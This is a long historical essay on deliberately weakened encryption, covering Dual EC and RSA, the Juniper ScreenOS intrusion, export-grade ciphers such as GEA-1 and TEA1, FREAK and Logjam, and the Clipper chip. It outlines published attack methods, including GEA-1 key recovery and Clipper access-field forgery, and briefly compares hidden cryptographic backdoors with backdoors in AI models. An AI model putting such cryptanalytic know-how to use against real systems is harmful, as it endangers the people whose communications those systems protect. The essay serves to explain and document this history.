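Software developers rarely design their own generators and usually take one from a list approved by a standards body. NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps the most influential list. NIST's documents listed two of its staff as authors and did not mention the NSA. One of them, John Kelsey, later confirmed that the NSA had provided Dual EC.

Dual EC first won approval internationally. In 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a nearly finished standard for random-number generators, which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. The American delegation objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005.

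In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public half of a key pair with a random private half. He added that Q could also be generated another way, but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it in public. Ten years later Kelsey wrote that he had missed the significance of this. His drafts suggest that he felt out of his depth, because beside the passage on Dual EC's security he left a note saying "here's the limit of my competence" and asking for help from colleagues or "one of the NSA guys".

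Two researchers at Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, applied in January 2005 for a patent that described the trapdoor and ways for law enforcement to use it. The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department, which recommended against keeping it secret, and it became public in July 2006. Ferguson also raised the issue in 2005 with the American committee working on a parallel standard. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that other users could reasonably make their own.

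NIST added instructions for making new points but advised against using them. Its laboratories would also certify only products that used the NSA's points, and federal buyers look for that certificate. NIST published the standard in June 2006 despite papers by academic cryptographers showing that Dual EC's output was measurably biased.

A revision in March 2007 made the trapdoor more useful. The original version let a program mix fresh data into the state before each request, which often broke the link between one output and the next state. The new version added another state update after each output, which restored the link. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler and faster change would have given better protection without helping an attacker.

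Shumow and Ferguson presented their analysis in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer held the secret number. But in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2007) pointed out that the generator was too slow for anyone to choose willingly and advised readers not to use it "under any circumstances". NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, and it kept Dual EC on the list.

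Many companies included Dual EC because it was part of the standard, but few relied on it. Microsoft and Cisco made other generators their default. The certified version of OpenSSL, a free encryption library that millions of websites use, had a bug that made it fail its own test whenever someone selected Dual EC, so probably nobody used it there. Standardizing Dual EC therefore did little to help eavesdroppers until a major supplier also made it the default.

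### The $10 million contract

RSA Security made Dual EC, a weak random-number generator, the default in its BSAFE toolkit. In the December 2013 Reuters article *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, Menn (2013) cited two sources familiar with the contract and reported that RSA had received $10 million in a deal with the NSA that set Dual EC as the preferred method. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. RSA had a long record of defending privacy and had helped defeat an NSA plan for a surveillance chip in the 1990s.

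*What do we know?* (ianG, 2013), a post to a cryptography mailing list, highlights other parts of Menn's report. RSA had adopted Dual EC before NIST approved it, and the NSA then cited its early use inside the government as a reason for approval. Former employees said that business managers had handled the deal. By then, most of the research group that once shaped BSAFE had left.

RSA's denial depends heavily on its wording, which concerns what the company knew and intended. RSA rejected the allegation of a secret contract to include a "known flawed" generator, and said it had never made any contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products". EFF pointed out that RSA did not deny the $10 million deal. In the same statement, RSA confirmed that it had made Dual EC the default in 2004, two years before NIST's standard.

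RSA's claim of ignorance in 2004 is believable. A writer on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, thought it was probably true, and several people told Menn that officials had presented the formula as a secure advance. "They did not show their true hand," one of them said of the NSA. RSA's account is much weaker for the six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. RSA said it kept Dual EC as an option because NIST still approved it. That explains why customers could select it, but not why it was the default, which NIST never asked anyone to make it. As far as the Princeton writer knew, RSA was the only major provider that had made it the default.

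RSA's executive chairman answered the criticism at the company's conference in February 2014. According to ASIS (2014), an association of security professionals, he said that RSA's work with the NSA had been public for nearly a decade. He did not address the terms of the contract, which nobody has published, so it is unclear whether the $10 million paid only for the default setting or also for ordinary licences.

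The fullest defence from the agency's side came from Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch until 2011. He said in May 2014 that the NSA had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and had expected nobody else to adopt it because it was ugly and slow. He also said the agency was happy for others to choose their own points. This is consistent with the NSA's 2005 reply, but not with a contract that made the generator the default for RSA's other customers. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on the payment or on the rule against certifying other points.

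George also argued that the attack was much harder in practice than critics assumed, and said that nobody who had made their own points had shown otherwise. But a team including Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen had posted a demonstration using their own points the month before. They put the points into four versions of widely used encryption software and attacked the protocol that secures web pages. On a cluster of 16 processors, the C-language version of BSAFE took at most 2.4 seconds to break. The Java version took about an hour because the protocol exposed two bytes fewer than a full block, so there were more combinations to try. The attack also worked on recorded traffic.

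A 2008 proposal called Extended Random would have exposed more of those bytes. An NSA employee co-wrote it, and the Defense Department paid for the work. Its stated purpose was to match the length of public random values to the strength of the encryption, although cryptographers knew of no attack that the extra length would stop. The proposal never became a standard, but BSAFE included it as an option.

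### The Snowden documents and NIST's withdrawal

The joint investigation of the Snowden documents appeared in September 2013, three months before Menn's report on the contract. The funded activities listed on the leaked budget page *SIGINT Enabling* include inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards for public-key technology, the field that includes elliptic curves. One aim for 2013 was to shape the world market in commercial cryptography to make it "more tractable" to the NSA's codebreakers.

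That page does not mention Dual EC or RSA. The link to Dual EC comes from the New York Times, which reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered a fatal weakness in a 2006 NIST standard. The newspaper said two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered the weakness in 2007, which fits Dual EC. According to the memos, the NSA wrote the standard and privately called the effort to get it adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse".

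There is strong circumstantial evidence that the NSA kept the secret number. The agency chose the points in secret, stopped Johnson from discussing a safer method, paid RSA Security to make the generator the default and ran a programme to weaken commercial products. There is no direct proof, because nobody outside the agency has seen the number.

NIST advised against using Dual EC that month. Its *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014) removed the generator in April, and the final version followed in June 2015. NIST later said that it "no longer had full trust" in the assumptions behind the algorithm's security. The standard had been in force for nine years, and a description of how the trapdoor worked had been public for all but the first month.

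RSA suffered some damage. EFF counted nine speakers who withdrew from its 2014 conference. One of them was the Finnish researcher Mikko Hyppönen, but he wrote that he didn't expect the company to suffer for its dealings with the NSA. Menn (2020), in *Spy agency ducks questions about 'back doors' in tech products*, reported that suppliers exposed for such deals, including RSA, lost credibility and customers. American firms that had made no such deals also lost business abroad, because foreign buyers couldn't tell which firms had.

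### Juniper's two safeguards

Juniper, a California maker of network equipment, bought NetScreen for $4 billion in 2004. NetScreen's devices combined a firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic crossing the internet between, for example, a bank's branches. The customers included nine of the world's ten largest telecommunications companies and the US Department of Defense. In October 2008 Juniper released version 6.2 of ScreenOS, the devices' operating system, which was the first version to contain Dual EC.

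When NIST advised against using Dual EC in 2013, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS should not be vulnerable. It said that it had generated its own Q in place of the NSA's, and that ScreenOS fed Dual EC's output into an older generator, X9.31, so outsiders would see only X9.31's output.

The first safeguard works only if nobody knows the secret number for Juniper's Q, and Juniper has never said how it generated that point. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) found in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that the second safeguard, X9.31, never ran in the normal configuration. They reconstructed the program from dozens of released versions.

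The cause was a counter shared by two routines. The main routine set it to zero and called the second, which reseeded X9.31 with bytes from Dual EC. The main routine was then supposed to fill a 32-byte output buffer with X9.31's output, eight bytes at a time, until the counter reached 32. But the second routine had left the counter at 32, so the filling loop never ran. The second routine had also stored the Dual EC bytes in the output buffer, and ScreenOS handed out those raw bytes as random numbers.

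Several experienced researchers missed the bug even though they suspected that one existed. So did the accredited laboratory that had certified ScreenOS. Juniper had also made other changes in the same release, and most of them helped an attacker:

| Feature | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of fresh starting values for X9.31 | Physical randomness | Dual EC |
| How often X9.31 restarts | After 10,000 requests | At every request |
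| Loop counter | Private to the main routine | Shared with the restarting routine |
| Length of a VPN nonce | 20 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Nonces made in advance | No | Yes |

The longer nonce matters because an attacker needs at least about 26 bytes of a block to recover the state in practice. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no security benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes. Making nonces in advance usually meant that the device generated a connection's nonce before the secret number that protected the connection. An eavesdropper who recorded one connection could therefore recover the state from the nonce, run the generator forward to the secret number and compute the key.

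The researchers tested this on a Juniper device they bought. They installed their own Q and decrypted connections in three configurations, using only the packets from the connection they were decrypting. One older configuration would have resisted the attack if the two ends had shared a strong password. As far as the team could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all the 2008 changes. Such a convenient set of changes in one release looks suspicious, but no one can tell from the released software whether anyone intended the result.

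### The intruder's Q

In 2012 an intruder broke into Juniper's network and made a small change to the source code of ScreenOS. It replaced the 32-byte x-coordinate of Q and the expected answer in a self-test that would otherwise have failed. Juniper then shipped the intruder's Q in its official updates from August and September 2012. Before the change, only people who knew the secret number for Juniper's Q, if there were any, could passively decrypt the VPN traffic. Afterwards the intruder could, assuming they had chosen the new Q so that they would know its secret number.

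The intruder did not need to access the devices again. No test could distinguish the altered software's output from the old version's, a problem that also arises with backdoors in AI models. Juniper found the change during an internal code review and announced it on December 17, 2015. It had received no reports that hackers had exploited the flaw, according to Reuters (2015), but it warned that customers had no way to tell whether anyone had decrypted their VPN traffic. Nextgov's *Juniper breach has feds worried* (2015) relayed a report that federal officials feared foreign spies had been reading encrypted government communications for three years. No victim other than Juniper has come forward.

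A second piece of unauthorised code was a master password, disguised as debugging code, that opened the devices to anyone who knew it. Checkoway and colleagues found it in a release from April 2013. A later Bloomberg investigation, *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), dated it to a separate break-in during 2014, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

Juniper's first repair restored its original Q. This locked out the intruder but kept the 2008 design, so anyone who knew the secret number for that Q could still have exploited it. Juniper promised to remove Dual EC from its random-number system only after the press covered the researchers' results, and it announced the removal in 2016.

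### Why Juniper used Dual EC

In 2016, Juniper told the researcher Andy Isaacson in a message that it had added Dual EC because of a "customer requirement". Menn first reported the message in 2020. Members of Congress pressed the company in June 2020. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) wrote that it relied on NIST's standards, that a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was probably responsible for the break-in, and that Dual EC had "neither caused nor aided" it. Juniper did not explain in the letter why it chose Dual EC. It confirmed to lawmakers that a customer had asked for Dual EC, but would not name the customer. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that nobody involved in the decision still worked there.

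Bloomberg's investigation identified the customer that wanted Dual EC as the Department of Defense, the NSA's parent agency. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees said that Pentagon representatives met NetScreen's engineering managers at least once a year to review planned upgrades. By 2008 the Pentagon had made Dual EC a condition for certain future contracts, although the standard contained three other generators that nobody had called suspicious. Some engineers were worried, and the company knew about the 2007 warning, but it went ahead because NIST had approved the algorithm and the Pentagon was a large customer.

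If this account is right, the Pentagon used its buying power and an approved standard to get Dual EC into Juniper's product, without a court order or a secret payment. Together these outweighed the engineers' doubts. But the account doesn't establish that the NSA could read the traffic, which would have required the secret number for Juniper's own Q. In early 2021 lawmakers asked the NSA whether it had requested that Juniper use P and Q values different from NIST's, whether it knew of a backdoor when it submitted Dual EC to NIST, and what law would permit one. Rep. Stephen Lynch's office published the questions. The NSA declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Wyden said it had refused to answer his questions about Juniper.

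Bloomberg also identified the intruders as APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. In 2020 two other people had told Menn that investigators blamed the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry rejected accusations made without conclusive evidence. According to Bloomberg, Juniper had detected break-ins in 2012 and 2014 but thought the intruders were trying to steal trade secrets, and told the FBI and the Defense Department so. The altered code stayed in its products.

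### Nobody but us

The NSA's case for a weakness like Dual EC rests on NOBUS, the belief that nobody else can use it. Mathematically, Dual EC is about as good a NOBUS design as possible. Swedish, Dutch and other codebreakers could also learn to exploit the weak ciphers in Crypto AG machines, whereas the method of attacking Dual EC has been public since 2006 and outsiders still can't use it without the secret number d.

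The Juniper intruder didn't need d, the original secret number. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained, in a thread that Muffett reproduced in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*, that an attacker could "rekey" such a system by swapping in a different Q. Even perfect protection of d would have made no difference, because anyone who held it would have lost access while the intruder gained it. Juniper's devices were in use across the US government, so the intruder could have used the weakness against the country that designed it.

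Defenders of NOBUS can reasonably reply that, as far as anyone knows, neither the NSA's secret number nor the one for Juniper's original Q ever leaked. Juniper's security failed, and an intruder who can rewrite a company's source code can do harm whether or not the product contains Dual EC. Juniper makes a similar point in its letter. A better-guarded code base, with independent checks on the constants, might have kept the intruder out.

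This reply is right about the break-in but underestimates how much Dual EC helped the intruder afterwards. Checkoway and colleagues argue that adding such a backdoor to a product without one generally takes a series of invasive changes, each of which raises the risk of discovery. At Juniper, Dual EC was already in place, with approval, and the intruder changed a few constants. A NOBUS weakness in a commercial product is therefore only as safe as the supplier's source code, which the agency doesn't control and which foreign intelligence services are trying to reach. Keeping the access secret also makes that code harder to defend, because the supplier's staff can't give special protection to a constant if nobody has told them why it matters.

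The NSA appears to have accepted part of this argument. Three former senior intelligence officials told Menn that since the Snowden leaks, the agency has had to weigh the fallout before it seeks a backdoor and arrange for some kind of warning if an adversary discovers and manipulates it. The agency would not give Wyden's office even an outline of the rules. In 2018 it told his staff about a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC, but later said it could not find the document. A commission appointed by President Obama recommended that the government never weaken commercial products, but the White House did not publicly adopt the recommendation. Its review of how agencies handle software flaws also left out the secret contracts with suppliers. A former senior NSA official told Menn that many technology companies had become nervous about covert work with the government, but the agencies kept trying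 because special access was too valuable to give up.

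## Weakened products for foreign buyers

A government can use export licensing to get a weaker product without paying the supplier or writing its standard, because companies often need a licence to sell encryption abroad. Until the end of 1996, American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and officials could withhold permission until a product was weak enough. Many suppliers therefore made two versions of one product, with weaker "export-grade" encryption in the version sold abroad. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys in its international edition. Crypto AG's owners had secretly divided their customers in a similar way.

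The agencies had a serious case for export limits. They could read foreign traffic only if foreigners used ciphers they could break, and mass-market software was about to give much stronger ones to any foreign ministry, army or criminal gang that bought a computer. Because most people use whatever encryption comes with a product, export limits would keep most foreign messages readable, even if a few adversaries wrote their own software. Companies and citizens at home could still buy strong protection.

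Manufacturers objected that foreign rivals would take their customers, so governments tried to coordinate their export controls. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and sensitive technology, raised their common key-length thresholds to 56 bits for most encryption products and 64 bits for mass-market software.

### The NSA's 24 bits in Lotus Notes

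Lotus Notes was an email and document-sharing program for large organisations. In the mid-1990s American customers got 64-bit keys and foreign customers got 40-bit keys. Foreign customers complained that 40 bits were too few. Their complaint was justified, because in August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez had broken a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days using idle time on his institute's computers.

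In January 1996 Lotus, by then part of IBM, announced a compromise with the US government. The international edition would now use 64-bit keys too, but the NSA would get a head start on each one:

1. The program chose a random 64-bit key and encrypted the message with it.
2. It encrypted 24 bits of that key with a public key belonging to the NSA. Anyone can lock data with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it.
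3. It attached the locked 24 bits to the message.

An NSA analyst who intercepted the message could decrypt the 24 bits and search for the other 40, which would take at most 2^40 trials, or about 1.1 trillion. Any other eavesdropper would need up to 2^64 trials, or about 18 billion billion, which is almost 17 million times as many. At the speed of EFF's DES machine, the full search would take the agency 12 seconds and anyone else about six and a half years.

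Lotus argued that the NSA gained nothing, since it could already search the 40-bit keys of the old edition, while customers were much better protected against everyone else. This is true, and the shortcut was a NOBUS ("nobody but us") design like Dual EC, useless to anyone without the NSA's private key. But every exported copy relied on that one key, and anyone who stole it could have used the shortcut to read years of recorded messages.

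Lotus had been open about the scheme, which its chief designer, Ray Ozzie, explained at a security conference, but many buyers didn't know about it. In 1997 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Sweden's members of parliament and thousands of its tax officials used the export edition, and officials were surprised to learn what it did. The programmer Adam Back later extracted the NSA's public key from the software. The key was labeled as belonging to "Big Brother" at "MiniTruth", the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

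### GEA-1: one weak cipher for everybody

Lotus could sell different editions to Americans and foreigners. This is harder for mobile phone networks, because phones cross borders and have to work with foreign equipment. So when the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed a cipher for GPRS, which gave many people their first mobile internet connection, it made one version for the whole world.

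ETSI's report on the work, *Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE)* (1998), lists the design criteria for the cipher later called GEA-1. It should take a 64-bit key and be "generally exportable", and the designers should make it as strong as they could within that limit. Six organisations split into a design team and an evaluation team, with about 150 working days for the evaluation. ETSI kept the specification confidential.

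More than two decades later, an anonymous source gave the GEA-1 algorithm to a group of academics. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) showed that its 64-bit key gave only 40 bits of security. GEA-1 turns the key into a 64-bit seed, which it loads into three shift registers, A, B and C, of the kind that Crypto AG also used. Registers A and C hold 64 bits between them, so they should have nearly 2^64 possible starting combinations, but they have only 2^40.

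This happens because the seed splits neatly into three parts. One part, worth 24 bits, affects only register B. Another, worth 32 bits, affects only A and C. The last 8 bits affect all three. An attacker can therefore treat B separately:

1. Calculate B's output for all 2^32 values of the 24-bit and 8-bit parts, and store the results in a table of 44.5 GiB. The attacker does this once.
2. Intercept some data and guess 65 bits of the original, which is feasible because internet packets start with predictable headers. This reveals 65 bits of the cipher's stream.
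3. Run A and C through all 2^40 values of the 32-bit and 8-bit parts. Each time, remove their output from the stream and look up the remainder in the table.

A match reveals the seed, from which the key can be derived. Building the table took half an hour, and the attack then took 25 minutes on a cluster of four 64-core processors.

To test whether this could be an accident, Beierle and colleagues generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as A and C. Of these pairs, 99.8% lost fewer than 5 bits and none lost more than 9, while GEA-1's pair loses 24. ETSI did not dispute the conclusion. In Vice's *Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened*, a spokesperson said that ETSI had followed "export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1".

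ETSI's report does not say which country's rules set the limit. France is the obvious candidate because a 1998 French decree relaxed the rules for products whose keys an attacker could find in 2^40 trials. But the same decree exempted ordinary mobile phones and, except for export, their base stations, so it only partly explains the number 40. About a year later, after governments eased their controls, ETSI produced GEA-2, in which the researchers found no deliberate weakness.

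The export rule weakened the product at home as well as abroad. A German subscriber on a network that used GEA-1 had the same 40 bits of protection as a subscriber in a country the agencies wanted to monitor.

### TEA1: 80 bits that shrink to 32

Police forces, armies, airports and power companies in much of the world talk over TETRA, a European radio standard also written by ETSI. Its four original ciphers all have 80-bit keys. ETSI reserved TEA2 for European emergency services and approved TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere, while TEA1 and TEA4 were for general use. But Zetter's *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* (2025) reports that only "friendly" states outside Europe could buy TEA3, and that others, such as Iran, got TEA1.

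ETSI gave the specifications only to approved manufacturers who signed confidentiality agreements, so three researchers at the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue bought a Motorola radio and extracted the ciphers from its software. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) explains that TEA1 mixes the ten bytes of its key, one at a time, into a register that holds only four. The cipher then uses only the 32-bit result, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. A consumer graphics card from 2016 tried them all in 52 seconds. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take about 460 million years.

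An eavesdropper can do this without transmitting anything, and can also do it with recordings. The key also lets an attacker forge messages, which matters on networks that carry commands to pipelines or substations.

The people responsible agree that the reduction in key length was deliberate. Crypto Museum's *TEA1* says that the Dutch firm Philips Crypto developed the cipher for ETSI in 1996 and 1997, and cites one of the developers, Cees Jansen, as saying that export approval required the shorter key. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee in charge of TETRA, gave the same reason to the journalist Kim Zetter, whose *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms* quotes him as saying that the committee would have preferred a stronger key.

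ETSI and Schneier disagree about what counts as a "backdoor". An ETSI spokesperson denied that TEA1 had one, and said that ETSI specified the standard "together with national security agencies" under export rules that determined its strength. Schneier, in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, replied that this was the definition of a backdoor. According to Dark Reading's *TETRA Owner Dismiss Backdoor Claims in Vulnerability Research*, ETSI reasons that a backdoor must be covert, and that everyone knew TEA1 was subject to export control.

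That defence would be stronger if buyers had known what the control did to the key. Customers could read that the key had 80 bits, but its reduction to 32 was disclosed only to parties bound to secrecy. Some officials knew more than the customers. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked 2006 American diplomatic cable about the sale of Italian TETRA radios to Iran, which described the encryption as "less than 40-bits".

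Operators have had few good options since 2023. Repairing TEA1 would make it incompatible with existing radios, and changing to another cipher means updating or replacing every device. Manufacturers have released software updates for a separate flaw that affects all four ciphers, but not for every model. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports Midnight Blue's finding that ETSI's fix for that flaw does not stop the attack. ETSI has also designed three new ciphers and decided to publish the old ones, which it had at first resisted. There appears to be no public count of the networks that still use TEA1.

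The usual advice to operators was to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that only the two radios in a conversation can remove. Special forces and intelligence teams are typical buyers of this extra layer. Midnight Blue examined one such product, from a radio made by the British company Sepura, and reported in August 2025 that one version cuts its 128-bit key to 56 bits. Zetter wrote that it isn't clear who uses the weakened version or whether they know. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* passed on the researchers' advice that users should check whether they have it.

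The times in the table below are all based on the speed of EFF's DES machine. That machine could test only DES keys, so the times show relative strength and are not predictions.

| Product | Advertised key and search time | Effective key and search time | Who could use the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus Notes, export edition | 64 bits, 6.6 years | 40 bits, 12 seconds | The NSA |
| GEA-1 | 64 bits, 6.6 years | 40 bits, 12 seconds | Anyone who knew the design |
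| TEA1 | 80 bits, about 435,000 years | 32 bits, a twentieth of a second | Anyone who knew the design |
| TETRA end-to-end, weakened version | 128 bits, about 120 billion billion years | 56 bits, about 9 days | Anyone who knew the design |

### The Aroflex machine for Turkey

Cees Jansen, who developed TEA1, had previously weakened a product intended for a foreign government. Argos, a Dutch investigative radio programme, reports in *Former Philips top cryptographer admits to compromising encryption devices* that he altered cipher machines bound for Turkey. The Dutch intelligence agency BVD and American services had assigned Philips the work.

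The Aroflex was a Siemens teleprinter with a Philips encryption unit bolted underneath. According to Crypto Museum's *Aroflex*, NATO's version, which entered service in 1982, used a secure chip, while Siemens sold a civilian version, the T-1000/CA, with a weak chip that had the same connections. Philips set the chips in hard resin and used a material that X-rays cannot penetrate, so a customer who opened both machines could hardly have compared the chips.

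An ordinary computer took about a month and a half to break even the weak chip. In 1977 Dutch naval intelligence and Philips developed a special chip that was 2,500 times faster, cutting the time to around half an hour. *Another Story of Bad 1970s Encryption* (Schneier, 2020) cites a Dutch newspaper's account that Middle Eastern and Asian countries bought the weakened machine. The Dutch shared their codebreaking device with the Americans and with their partners in the Maximator alliance.

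Turkey, a NATO member, had the genuine Aroflex for alliance traffic. Around 1983 it asked for the same machine for its embassies but was told that the model was for NATO use only. It turned down the T-1000/CA, probably because it suspected the weakness. The CIA then asked Siemens for a special version that would be stronger but still exploitable.

Siemens declined. Crypto Museum's explanation is that Philips controlled the cipher and Siemens did not. Argos' *Cryptoleaks in the Netherlands*, which draws on a secret German evaluation of the Crypto AG operation, reports that Germany refused to cooperate and that the NSA then turned to Philips, "who complied". Both accounts may be right, but the refusal was a matter of policy only in the second.

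Philips and Dutch intelligence supplied a machine whose output looked like a real Aroflex's but whose cipher was about as weak as the civilian version's. Turkish embassies used it from mid-1988. The partners' existing device could not break the cipher, but faster computers could. The CIA kept the method from the BND, probably as a punishment, so German codebreakers could not read Turkey's diplomatic messages for the rest of the Cold War. Siemens' refusal changed who built the machine and which allies could read its messages, but Turkey still got an exploitable cipher.

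In 1989 Chinese representatives saw a demonstration of the weaker machine in Hong Kong and recognised from the output that it was not an Aroflex. Philips modified a prototype to imitate the real machine, but never put it into production.

### Weak modes that outlived the rules

The United States lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption in January 2000, but the weak ciphers made to meet those limits stayed in the software. A browser and a website begin a connection by agreeing on a cipher that both support. Websites kept supporting these export-grade ciphers so that old foreign browsers could still connect, and many administrators never removed them.

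In March 2015 researchers from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere announced the FREAK attack. The attacker sits between the browser and the site, for example on a public wireless network, and changes the browser's opening request to one for export-grade encryption. A site that still supports it replies with a 512-bit RSA key, the longest the export rules had allowed. Because of a bug, several major browsers accepted this short key even though they had not requested one. An attacker breaks an RSA key by finding the two prime factors of a large number, so RSA keys need to be much longer than ordinary cipher keys. The team factored a 512-bit key in about seven hours, using about $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same short key until they restarted, so one factorisation could expose many visitors.

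More than a quarter of all encrypted websites were open to this, including the NSA's own.

Two months later another group published Logjam, which did the same to Diffie-Hellman, a different method of agreeing on a key. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself rather than a browser bug. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of preparation for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular sites with encryption were vulnerable.

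GEA-1 also lasted. ETSI banned it from new phones in 2013, but Beierle and colleagues found that all six phones they tested from 2016 to 2018, including two iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy, still accepted it. By then hardly any operator used the cipher, but an attacker with a fake base station could make a phone reuse an old key with GEA-1, recover that key, and decrypt an earlier session protected by a much better cipher. The attack works only if the operator still relies on the old GSM authentication method. The industry's certification scheme added a check for GEA-1 in January 2021, and Ruhr University Bochum (2021) reported that ETSI would drop GEA-2 from phones as well.

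TETRA networks that support several ciphers have the same problem because, according to The Hacker News, they use the same network key for all of them. An attacker can recover that key through TEA1 and then read or forge traffic that other radios protect with TEA2 or TEA3.

### Did the two-grade system meet its aim?

Selling weakened products to foreign buyers worked for a time, at least against those who trusted the advertised product. Foreign users of mass-market American software mostly had 40-bit keys for several years, and the United States read Turkey's diplomatic messages. Agencies have published nothing on what they learned from export-grade traffic, so outsiders cannot assess its value in the way historians have tried to for Crypto AG.

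The limits were least effective against the targets that agencies care about most. China recognised the weaker machine, and Turkey rejected the first one it was offered. Anyone with an internet connection could get PGP, a free program for strong email encryption that spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The limits also failed to reserve access for governments. By 1995 one researcher had broken 40-bit encryption with borrowed computers, and by the 2010s the weakness endangered ordinary users, at home and abroad, more than it endangered any foreign army.

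Export control can't explain the secrecy either. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* points out that ETSI could have openly given TEA1 a 32-bit key and met the same rules. The 80-bit key format may have an innocent explanation, since it let radios and key-management systems handle all four ciphers alike. But a power company that had been told the key was 32 bits would have known to add its own protection or buy something else.

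## Open demands for access: the Clipper chip, Yahoo, Lavabit and Apple

The power companies that bought TEA1 radios could not object to the shortened key because nobody had told them about it. In the five disputes below, a government told the company what it wanted, and sometimes the public also found out. The company could then comply, go to court, close the service or withdraw the product, and the outcomes differed widely.

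### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. The device worried the FBI, which relied on wiretaps. The NSA had designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, at the Justice Department's request. The chip used a secret cipher called Skipjack, whose 80-bit key had about 16 million times as many possible values as a DES key. But the government would hold a copy of a key for every chip, an arrangement called key escrow.

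FBI director William Sessions (1993) set out the plan in a February memo to the White House. The government would buy 9,000 of AT&T's devices for about $1,000 each, probably with money seized from criminals. Two agencies with no role in law enforcement would each keep half of every chip's key and release it only under a court order or other legal authority.

No law required AT&T to cooperate. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the company agreed to replace DES with the new chip, recalled its original model and announced the Clipper version when the government unveiled the chip in April 1993. The order for thousands of devices was one incentive. Another, which applied to the whole industry, was that products with Clipper would be exempt from export limits on strong encryption.

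Clipper gave the police access through a 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field:

1. The two telephones agree on a fresh 80-bit key for the call.
2. The sender's chip encrypts that key with its own permanent key, which the factory installed. It adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the other data. It then encrypts the whole package with a "family key" that all the chips share.
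3. The chip sends the package ahead of the call. The receiving chip refuses to decrypt anything until a valid package arrives.
4. An agent with a court order records both the package and the call, uses the family key to read the serial number, and asks the two agencies for their halves of that chip's permanent key. The combined halves unlock the key for the call.

Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher who later co-wrote the 1996 paper on key lengths, wanted to know what would stop someone from using Skipjack without giving the police a usable package. The NSA lent him a plug-in computer card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish his findings.

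Very little stopped a Clipper user from forging the package meant to give wiretappers the key. The receiving chip does not know the sender's permanent key, so it can check only the package's checksum, not whether the encrypted key inside is real. The checksum is 16 bits long, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user can generate random strings and test them on his own card until one passes, which takes 65,536 tries on average. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, measured 38 milliseconds per try, so an average search would take about 42 minutes, or less than 45 seconds with 60 cards. An honest user's chip would accept the forged package, but a wiretapper who opened it would find random bits instead of a serial number and a key.

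A delay of 42 minutes was too long for telephone calls, which were probably the government's richest source of wiretap evidence, but tolerable for email and stored files. A 32-bit checksum would have made the search take about five years. The package had no spare room for one, but Blaze suggested making room by including only 64 bits of the call's key. Wiretappers would then have to search for the other 16 bits, which would take a few seconds.

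NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, made two fair points. The forgery did not help anyone eavesdrop on Clipper's users, and anyone who wanted to avoid the police could more easily buy a different encryption device. But the second point was also the critics' main objection to the scheme, because a voluntary system would mostly give the police access to people who did not mind giving it. According to the history *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the FBI responded by arguing for a ban on encryption that did not meet the government's requirements. The administration kept the system voluntary.

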